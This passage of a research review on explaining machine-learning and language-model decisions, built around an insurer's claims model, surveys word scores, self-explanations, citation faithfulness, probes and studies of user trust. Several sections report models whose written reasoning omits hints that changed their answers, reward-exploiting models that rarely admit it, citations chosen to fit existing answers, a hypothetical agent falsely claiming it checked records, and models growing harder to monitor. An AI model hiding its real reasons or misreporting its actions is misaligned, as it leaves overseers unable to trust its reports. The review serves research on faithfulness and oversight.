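None of these studies observed a team choosing a method, so it is unclear how much goals matter relative to convenience. A better test would compare teams with the same models and software but different goals. If teams that wanted to debug and teams that wanted to reassure clients still chose the same method, convenience would be a less likely explanation and the method's flexibility a more likely one.

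Convenience can be a good reason to choose a method. A method that engineers can run on every claim may find more faults than a slightly more faithful one that they can run on only a few. The danger is that a team also shows people whatever the software produces by default. The insurer could compute all its word scores with SHAP, then give the engineer every score from thousands of claims and the handler only three phrases. The claimant would still need to know a realistic change that would have led the model to accept her claim, which SHAP doesn't provide.

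## What serves as an explanation when the system is a large language model?

When a large language model writes a letter instead of choosing a label, a team can look for explanations in the reasons the model gives, the sources it cites, a log of the steps it took, or the numbers inside it. Each is useful for some purposes, but none reliably shows why the model wrote what it did.

### Word scores for a letter

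Suppose the insurer replaces its classifier with a language model that reads each claim and writes to the claimant. LIME and SHAP could score the words of a claim because the classifier produced a single number, the probability of acceptance. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has its own probability, which depends on the claim and everything the model has written so far.

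If every word is one token, scoring the effect of each word in a 200-word claim on each word in the model's 300-word letter takes 60,000 scores. Earlier words in the letter also influence later ones, which adds 44,850 scores. Most of the scores would concern word choices that interest nobody, such as "unfortunately" instead of "regrettably".

The engineer can narrow the question with a contrastive explanation, which scores words by their effect on the choice between two possible next words, such as "refuse" and "accept". Or she can reduce the whole letter to one number by using a second program to classify whether it refuses the claim. With this second method, the model must write a new letter for each altered copy of the claim, so LIME's default of 5,000 copies would require 1.5 million words to explain one refusal. The scores would also not explain the rest of the letter, including any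 false statement about the policy.

*Developing a user-centered explainability tool to support the NLP Data Scientist* (Nelen, 2024), a master's thesis done at the publisher Elsevier, describes a tool that displayed word scores, contrastive explanations and the model's uncertainty. The tool fitted into data scientists' work and helped them understand the model, but the explanations did not give them what they mainly wanted, a way to make the model more accurate.

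### When a provider runs the model

Many teams could not use a tool like this because they send text to a provider's interface and get text back. Nelen limited the study to open models because more explanation methods work when the model's internals are accessible.

An engineer can still delete a sentence from the claim and ask the provider's model for another letter. But the model may write a different letter each time for the same claim, so one changed letter doesn't prove that the sentence mattered. She would have to compare, say, 20 letters written from the full claim with 20 written from the claim without that sentence, and pay for all 40.

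### The model's own account

The easiest way to get an explanation is to prompt the model for one. The output might be, "I recommended refusal because the leak had developed over several months." Handlers and claimants can read a self-explanation like this, and it costs very little to generate and works through any provider's interface. It therefore suits a team that wants to justify decisions. However, the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what influenced the decision.

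Self-explanations do contain information, though. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what a model will do next. The researchers gave a model a short description of a case, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. They then chose another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two facts. A second language model predicted the first model's answer to the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.

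Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 80% accurate with it, the result is 0.10/0.30, or a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Explanations improved the predictions for every model, by 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outsider can't infer from the case and the answer.

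Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions were wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

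Prediction is a sensible test for the claims handler, who wants to know which other claims the model would refuse. It does not fully test faithfulness, because an explanation could accurately describe what a model tends to answer without describing how it reaches those answers. The cases were also short profiles with yes-or-no answers, so they resemble the old classifier's decisions more than the insurer's new letters.

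### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems more trustworthy than an explanation written afterwards, because it could have influenced the answer. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers can add something to the question that they know will influence some answers, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

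In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which later extended the experiment. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so looking thorough is no sign that an explanation is faithful.

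The same thing could happen at an insurer if a handler added "my manager thinks we should refuse this one" to a claim. The model might change its recommendation from accepting the claim to refusing it, then write three paragraphs attributing the refusal to gradual damage, without mentioning the manager's opinion.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training models to get answers right made their stated reasoning only a little more faithful, and the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints to earn a reward, they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

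Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from a broad test of academic subjects and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the runs with a hint, and the results include only these cases.

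The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% of cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. A team therefore can't assume that a larger model's reasoning is more faithful, and has to test the model it uses.

The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was lowest, at 35.5%, for consistency hints, which present an answer as one the model has already given. Sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone favours a particular answer, had the next lowest rate, at 53.9%. These are probably more worrying for the insurer, because handlers may often tell the model what they think.

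These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The large differences between models are probably real, but a difference of a few points between two studies means little.

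The reader may also see the less informative part of the text. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and leave it out of their answers. Part of the gap may be due to answers being shorter, and a keyword search can't distinguish mentioning a hint from admitting to following it. Either way, a handler who sees only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

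Hints are an artificial test, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use. Young describes a study of 445 logic puzzles where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness rate would hide this difference.

Researchers can also test written reasoning by changing it. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model had not depended on that part of the text. Young reports that the results varied a great deal from task to task.

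For some tasks, a team can make the reasoning determine the answer by having the model translate the question into a short program, which a computer then runs. The insurer could do this to calculate how much of a repair bill to pay, but not to decide whether a leak was gradual, because nobody can reduce that to a formula. The program also would not show why the model translated the question as it did.

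### Harder problems with nothing written down

Written reasoning is more likely to include the important steps if the model could not have reached its answer without writing them down, but models can increasingly reach answers without doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in their technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

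According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six minutes.

The trend seems to come from general progress in building models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after their initial training can also solve more without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. OpenAI calls this ability an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model. The written reasoning of a model with this ability can still be true, but there is one less reason to think it is complete. A routine water claim is presumably much easier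 than a 40-minute competition problem, so the insurer's model may not need to write anything before deciding.

Written reasoning is still useful to an engineer who is looking for faults. If it mentions the surveyor's letterhead, she can test whether the letterhead matters by removing it and running the model again. If it doesn't, she has learned very little, because the letterhead may still have influenced the model.

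### Did the source support the answer or produce it?

Document search tools and chat assistants often explain their answers by citing sources. Many use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer based on the passages found. The insurer's letter might cite clause 7 of the policy, which excludes gradual damage.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the statement.

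The paper's example is a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites two documents. The first states that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from this document, or it may have produced the answer without it and then picked a document that agreed. The citation is correct either way, but it is faithful only if the model took the answer from the document. The second document only mentions Berlin, so citing it is incorrect.

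Post-rationalisation means choosing a source to fit an existing answer. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured how common it is. Roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful, and one agent did slightly worse. This is understandable, since the reward depended only on the answer.

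The researchers used only free computing resources, so the results may not apply to the largest models. Models also tend to have learned much of what is in Wikipedia. They are less likely to have memorised an insurer's private policy, though they may well have learned that household policies usually exclude gradual damage.

For the handler, a correct citation may be enough. If clause 7 excludes the damage, she can justify the refusal whether or not the model used the clause. However, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that a citation that played no part in the answer can make the answer look more credible than it is.

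The engineer needs faithful citations. Suppose the insurer rewrites clause 7 to cover gradual leaks that the customer could not have seen. A model that uses the clause will start accepting such claims, while one that relies on general knowledge may keep refusing them and cite the new clause as its reason. She can check whether the model uses the clause by editing it in a test copy and seeing whether the letters change.

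### What fact-checkers asked for

Fact-checkers judge sources for a living, and they ask for information that a citation leaves out. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from five continents in the summer of 2024. The interviewees use language tools rather than build them, but a team building such a tool would have to satisfy them.

Eight of the ten said an explanation of a verdict must include the sources. One, a journalist and trainer in the United States, would "still click through to each of those sources" to check that the AI had represented them accurately. Participants preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official statistics, whereas automated systems tend to rely on news articles or Wikipedia. So a correct citation to a news article would not always satisfy them.

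The fact-checkers also wanted to know how the tool had searched and why it had selected its evidence. They publish their own work so that readers can repeat each step, and they wanted the same from a tool. The American trainer said a journalist could follow an explanation that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and narrowed them down by keyword. The same trainer had once been given a 20-page academic paper on deep learning as an explanation and could not understand it.

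Confidence scores were hard to interpret. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked a director of a Polish organisation. A colleague in Poland wanted to know why a tool was uncertain, for example because the data came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted. Warren and colleagues add that a tool should detect when it lacks the evidence for a verdict and identify what is missing, so that the fact-checker can ask an expert. In the kitchen case, the missing evidence might be a plumber's report.

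Nine of the ten talked about being able to verify an explanation and nine about replicating it, but only three about faithfulness. This makes sense for their purpose, because a fact-checker who has repeated the search and read the sources has her own grounds for the verdict and no longer depends on the model's. The insurer's handler could check one disputed claim this way, but not eighty in a day.

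Most fact-checkers had little interest in how a tool picked out claims worth checking, because mistakes at that stage had little consequence and they could use several tools.

### Logs of an agent's steps

A fact-checker who wants to know what a tool searched for should not have to rely on the model's description, which is another self-explanation. The software that runs the search can record the query. Such records matter more when the model is an agent, which carries out a task in several steps using tools such as search engines, databases and email. A log can list each tool the agent used, the request it sent and the result.

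Suppose the insurer's agent opens the kitchen claim, searches the policy for "gradual damage", looks up the claimant's earlier claims and drafts a refusal. After a complaint, the compliance officer could use the log to reconstruct these steps. If the agent's letter stated that it had checked the weather records, she could see from the log that it had not. Such a log is better for control and accountability than any of the model's own statements, provided the surrounding software writes it.

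For Taylor and colleagues, overseeing agents includes following what they do in use and, after an incident, understanding what happened. They note that a second language model now commonly reviews an agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning, or both. The second model is needed because a long task can produce far more log entries than a compliance officer could read.

A log records an agent's actions but not its reasons. The compliance officer can see that the agent looked up the claimant's earlier claims, but not whether they affected the refusal. To find out, the engineer would have to rerun the task several times with a different claims history and compare the results.

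### Readings of a model's internal states

A team that runs its own model can examine the numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations of particular outputs from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. The simplest tool for examining the model's numbers is a probe, a small classifier trained on them.

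Probes can test written reasoning without relying on its content. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research that used probes to find models that settled on an answer early and then kept writing out reasoning. If the insurer's engineer found this in her model, she would have reason to suspect that it reached its decision before writing the paragraphs about gradual damage.

Google already runs probes on the public versions of Gemini, drawing on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026). In that paper, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes for detecting attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks. Existing designs performed poorly on inputs much longer than those in their training data, so the researchers developed new ones.

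Google uses the probe for control. Its score helps Google decide whether a request is dangerous, but it does not explain anything to the user. The insurer could not build a similar probe for a model it reaches through a provider's interface. Even with access, engineers can only use a probe to detect something they have thought of and have examples of. OpenAI, which has full access to its own models, mentions internal states as one way to monitor them but says it has so far also relied on written reasoning.

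### How product teams look for causes

Teams that build products on other companies' models seem to do most of their investigating without any of these methods. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 practitioners about how they evaluate such products. They worked in healthcare, law, education and other fields, for organisations from tiny start-ups to very large companies. Most used models through a provider's interface.

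The study identifies ten evaluation practices, none of which is an explanation method. Seventeen people collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts and 13 ran automated tests. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system and judging whether its answers seemed right. One writer of a creative tool kept a huge spreadsheet of prompts and marked the results out of ten, but said the marks were still based on vibes.

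The interviewers asked about evaluation, not explanation, so some participants may have used explanation methods without mentioning them. But participants talked at length about a problem that explanations are supposed to solve. Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning their results into improvements. "Which dials do I change?" asked a data scientist who worked on tools for law enforcement. Often, participants could not tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the wording of the prompt, the documents the search had found or one of many settings.

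User feedback often didn't help teams work out what to change. One team tested a training chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team accepted the criticism but didn't know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its persona or the length of its replies.

Some teams checked whether answers were "grounded" in the documents the system had retrieved, and three participants used a language model to judge their product's answers. One team chose groundedness partly because its product managers could understand it, but had no plan for what to do when the score was low. A groundedness check can show that a document supports the answer, but not that the model used the document.

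Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, such as the prompt, and measuring the effect before the next change. They also suggest recording each change and its result, and asking experts to explain why an answer is wrong rather than only mark it. These recommendations draw on what the more successful teams did, but the study did not test them.

Changing one part of the system is much like deleting one word from a claim, and has the same limitations. One participant said that a model worked "two times in five". If an engineer changes the prompt and the model then works three times in five, she needs many more runs to tell whether the change helped, because a model with an unchanged success rate of 40% would do at least that well about 32% of the time.

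Parts of the system can also interact, as "not" and "good" did in the film review. A data scientist in the study described failures caused by a combination of six components, and needed a separate set of tests to find the cause. If a new prompt and shorter search passages help only when used together, an engineer who tries each change separately will reject both.

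## Do explanations give users well-founded trust?

Explanations usually make people more willing to follow a system's advice but rarely make them much better at distinguishing good advice from bad. The clearest exceptions are tasks where the explanation makes an answer quick to check.

Practitioners who hope that explanations will build trust are assuming that users will read them, use them to judge the output more accurately, and then rely on the output when it is right but not when it is wrong. Trust can rise even if one of these steps fails, but then it doesn't depend on whether the system is reliable.

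### Trust that depends on the system's quality

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues suggest a way to test whether trust is warranted, meaning that it is caused by the system's actual trustworthiness. Researchers would measure users' trust, change how trustworthy the system is, perhaps by making its predictions worse, and measure trust again. The insurer could test its handlers on old claims, using recommendations from a deliberately weakened model. If the handlers accepted as many recommendations as before, their trust must have come from something other than the model's quality.

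Studies of trust must also give users something to lose. A person who already knows the answer doesn't depend on the system, so asking whether she trusts it reveals little. Paying participants for correct answers, as several research teams have done, gives them at least a small stake.

Warranted trust doesn't always need an explanation. A claims handler might trust a model because its reasoning matches what she considers good reasoning, which Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call intrinsic trust, or because it has a good record on similar claims, which they call extrinsic trust. Explanations mainly support intrinsic trust, and only for people who know what good reasoning about a claim looks like.

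Experimenters usually run a simpler test than the one Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose. They compare how often people accept a system's right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones. The difference between the two rates measures discernment, and accuracy can rise even if discernment doesn't.

Suppose each case has two possible answers and the system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Users accept 70% of its answers without explanations and 90% with them, and in both conditions they accept right and wrong answers equally often. With only two possible answers, a user who rejects the wrong one chooses the right one.

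| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions by user and system together | 62 | 74 |

Accuracy has risen by 12 points, which would look like a success in a product trial, but overreliance has also risen, from 14 cases to 18. Discernment is zero in both columns, and the system alone would have scored 80 on accuracy.

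To beat the system, users have to reject its wrong answers at more than four times the rate they reject its right ones, because it gives four times as many right answers as wrong ones. For example, if they accepted 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, they would be correct 84% of the time (76% from accepting right answers and 8% from rejecting wrong ones), compared with 80% for the system.

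These measures work across many decisions but can judge a person unfairly on a single one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical user who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If she follows the system in a case where it fails, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, although following it was sensible. Fok and Weld prefer to judge whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, given what she knew. A manager should therefore look at a handler's decisions over a month, not at one unlucky refusal.

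### Reading the explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers from a fictional assistant called Theta, four right and four wrong. Half of the answers included an explanation and half included three links to sources, so each combination of correctness, explanation and links appeared once. The researchers had prepared the answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The explanations gave reasons to believe an answer was true and did not describe how the model had reached it.

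Many participants paid little attention to the sources and explanations. Of the 308, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was right and gave no sources, people spent 1.05 minutes per question if the answer had no explanation and 1.08 minutes if it had one, even though an explanation could be well over 100 words long. They presumably skimmed the explanations or spent less time thinking for themselves.

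To discourage skimming, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, made their explanations appear word by word and withheld the answer buttons until the text was complete. A claims handler with eighty claims to process would probably not put up with this, so such experiments may overstate how much people read at work.

Some users can't read the explanation at all. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user evaluations of explanation methods and found that most explanations relied on charts, heatmaps or other visual displays. Only one study included participants who reported a visual impairment. A blind claims handler can't use a coloured heatmap unless someone also provides the same information in words.

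### Judging the answer

An explanation helps users only if it leaves a different impression when the answer is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations mostly did not. Participants rated how well Theta had justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. For answers with explanations but no sources, the average rating was 5.52 when Theta was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta answered correctly without giving sources, 71% of participants said they were likely to ask one if there was no explanation, but only 28% if there was. The drop was almost as large when Theta was wrong, from 65% to 28%, even though a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake.

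People did notice some plain contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil, for instance, answered yes but gave the country's population as about 213 million out of 430 million, roughly half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

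*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar weakness when people read flawed step-by-step reasoning from models. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and those with more trust detected fewer errors. Trust may have made them careless, or they may have kept their trust because they missed the errors. The findings suggest that a bad argument for refusing a claim is unlikely to deter a handler who already wants to refuse it.

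Explanations can increase confidence without improving judgement. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 students visual puzzles (not a language task) and revealed the AI's help in stages. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

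### Relying on the right answers

Early experiments on text gave mixed results, and the worked example helps explain why. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The classifier that helped them was right 87% of the time.

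People working alone got 51.1% right, which is close to guessing. Seeing the classifier's prediction raised this to 61.9%, and adding a heatmap of the ten most influential words raised it to 72.5%. Participants who saw the heatmap followed the classifier, which was 87% accurate, in 78.7% of cases. Someone who followed it equally often but at random would be right 0.787 × 87% + 0.213 × 13% = 71.2% of the time, only 1.3 points less. The participants therefore seem to have gained from following a good classifier more often, and very little from knowing when to follow it.

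Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that shaded random words. People who saw it followed the classifier in 73.4% of cases, significantly more often than people who saw only the classifier's prediction. People who saw the real heatmap followed the classifier more often still, so the content mattered, but part of the effect came from seeing something that looked like an explanation.

Bansal and colleagues then chose tasks where the system was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain less from simply following it more often. Their study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), used beer reviews, book reviews, and logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each condition had around 100 participants. Some saw the system's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short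 written argument for the LSAT questions.

On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the system was 84% accurate. People reached 89% when they saw the system's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights from LIME. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the system's answer made people less accurate when the system was wrong.

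Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for a second answer when the system's confidence was low. This made people less inclined to follow the system's recommendations in those cases, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy.

The results from Kim and colleagues show the same pattern for language-model answers. The first two columns of figures in the table come from their experiment. The last two columns show how many decisions in 100 would be correct if the assistant were right 50 or 80 times, calculated from these rates and assuming people behaved as in the experiment.

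| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if right in 50 | Correct decisions if right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7 | 66.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5 | 68.5 |

When people saw no extra material, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. We can therefore infer little about easier questions from the low figures in the table.

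Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources conflicted with it. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a tool that cites poor sources might not have this effect.

Which presentation looks best depends on how often the assistant is right. Users do best with sources alone when it is right 50 times in 100, and with sources plus an explanation when it is right 80 times in 100, since accepting more answers then improves their scores. At 80, however, every group would score well below the assistant alone.

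Marusich and colleagues tested whether it matters how persuasive an explanation is. Their 320 participants predicted people's incomes or students' exam results from a short table of facts rather than from text. All of them saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and most also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the extremely persuasive style did not increase this further. An exploratory analysis suggested that many of the additional predictions people accepted were wrong. If so, the explanations had made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, which would help explain why relying more on a fairly accurate model did not make them more accurate.

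The most favourable recent result comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong. Students who saw only the answers were 48.5% accurate. Those who also saw the model's explanations were 72.5% accurate, which was better than the 60% accuracy of the answers they were shown.

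The explanations seem to have helped students tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Students with explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers, compared with 62.5% for those without. When the model was wrong, they found the correct answer in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5%, but they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Each group had only 20 students, all from science and technology subjects, and ten questions are limited evidence for such a large effect.

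Similar cases may also help users more than highlighted words. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues that used one task with text and one with tables of facts. Showing similar examples was the only condition tested that improved people's overall performance. The insurer could show the handler two past claims that resemble the kitchen claim, along with the experts' final decisions. This would give her some evidence about the claim that did not come from the model's reasoning.

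### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* why explanations help in some tasks and not in others. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier.

Suppose the insurer's model is wrong in one recommendation out of five, and the handler later spends 30 minutes dealing with complaints about each wrong decision. A check that catches every mistake then saves her an average of 6 minutes per claim, before counting the time the check takes. If checking means rereading the claim and the policy for 15 minutes, she saves time by accepting everything. If the explanation quotes the relevant clause and the claimant's sentence about when the leak began, she may be able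 to check in 3 minutes, which would save her time overall. If it only highlights "several months", she still has to do most of the 15 minutes' rereading.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. People had to pick the real exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained each suggestion by highlighting a path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

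The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), because following a path is much easier than searching for one. Written directions ("left, up, right") took a lot of effort to follow and worked no better than having no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw a path that turned blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong answer.

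People also overrelied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. This is a problem for claims handling, because a wrong refusal hurts the claimant much more than the handler, so the handler may skip a check that the claimant would have wanted.

Fok and Weld apply much the same reasoning to language tasks. If an assistant answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If a classifier calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The highlights might accurately show what influenced the classifier, but the reader can't tell from them whether it was right.

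An explanation can help someone with a single decision even if it isn't faithful, so a correct citation can be enough for the handler.

Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations let people check the system's answers in five of them, four of which were question-answering tasks. In all five, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone. This was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true without explanations.

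This is an impressive split, but Fok and Weld chose which explanations counted as checkable when they could already see the results of each experiment. They classified the LSAT questions from Bansal and colleagues as a task where explanations did not allow checking, yet students in the later LSAT experiment gained a lot from explanations. The argument could still hold if ChatGPT-5's explanations gave students more of the reasoning to check. The explanations that Bansal and colleagues used were at most two sentences long, and when Cohen and colleagues tried them again, students reached only 55.5%. Because the argument can explain either result, testing it requires measuring how hard explanations are to check before the experiment begins. The maze studies come closer to this because the researchers deliberately varied how hard checking was.

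Many claims also have no answer that a handler can look up. She can confirm that clause 7 excludes gradual damage, but she still has to judge whether this leak was gradual. If the model quotes a clause that doesn't apply, she knows that this reason is bad, but another clause may still exclude the damage.

### What people say about their trust

Much of the research on explanations and trust measures how people say they feel about a system, not what they do with it. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies, mostly of systems that do not generate text or images, and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

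The studies' results also varied much more than chance would produce, so the average may describe few of them well. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, and the rest used interviews or observation.

Even a strong correlation between explanations and trust would not show that the trust was warranted. An insurer might add explanations to two models, one right 95% of the time and the other 55%, and find that users' trust in both rises by one point on a questionnaire. The correlation would be positive, but users would benefit only from trusting the first model more. Good explanations would have raised trust in the first model and lowered it in the second. The correlation across both models might then have been zero, so a weak correlation is not evidence against explanations either.

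A correlation can't show what caused users' trust unless the researchers randomly chose who received an explanation. Users who already like a system may rate both its explanations and its trustworthiness highly.

People's questionnaire answers can also differ from their behaviour. In the LSAT experiment, students' ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the kinds of help they received, although their accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 72.5%. The experiment could have missed a real difference in trust because it had so few students, but the ratings would have been a poor guide to which kind of help worked. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that changing the task can change how much people rely on a system without changing how much they say they trust it.

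### When reassuring clients is a mistake

The practitioners who wanted to reassure clients were often right that explanations would do so. If the model is good, the extra acceptance also improves decisions, as in the rise from 62 to 74.

Telling users how accurate the model has been may work just as well. In Lai and Tan's study, participants who were told that the classifier was about 87% accurate, but saw no heatmap, were right 74.6% of the time, compared with 72.5% with the heatmap. It is also more honest than showing a heatmap that persuades people partly by being there. The insurer's clients would need to know how the model performs on their own claims, and someone would have to keep that information up to date.

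Reassuring users conflicts with calibrating their trust when the model is bad at some kinds of case. Suppose the 100 recommendations in the worked example concern 70 burst pipes, where the model is right in 66, and 30 thefts, where it is right in 14. Raising acceptance from 70% to 90% for both kinds of case increases correct decisions to 74, but makes decisions about thefts slightly worse. A client who knew the model's record on each could accept every recommendation about pipes and decide the thefts herself. If she got 21 of the 30 thefts right, the total would be 87. For that, the vendor would have to make her trust the model less on thefts, which a salesperson may be reluctant to do.

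Vendors may also reject the measures that work best, because customers dislike them. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had to think before they could see the AI's advice. This reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's good advice, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports similar drawbacks for language models. Marking uncertain words reduced overreliance, but it often slowed people down and did not reliably help them distinguish good answers from bad. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could help.

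A vendor can test which kind of trust its explanations create by including old claims with known outcomes in a trial, some of which the model got wrong. Half of the client's handlers would see explanations and half would not. If the explanations raise acceptance of right recommendations more than wrong ones, the vendor has good grounds to advertise them. If they raise both equally, the explanations help the vendor sell the model, but the client would do better to ask for the model's error rates.

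## Do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

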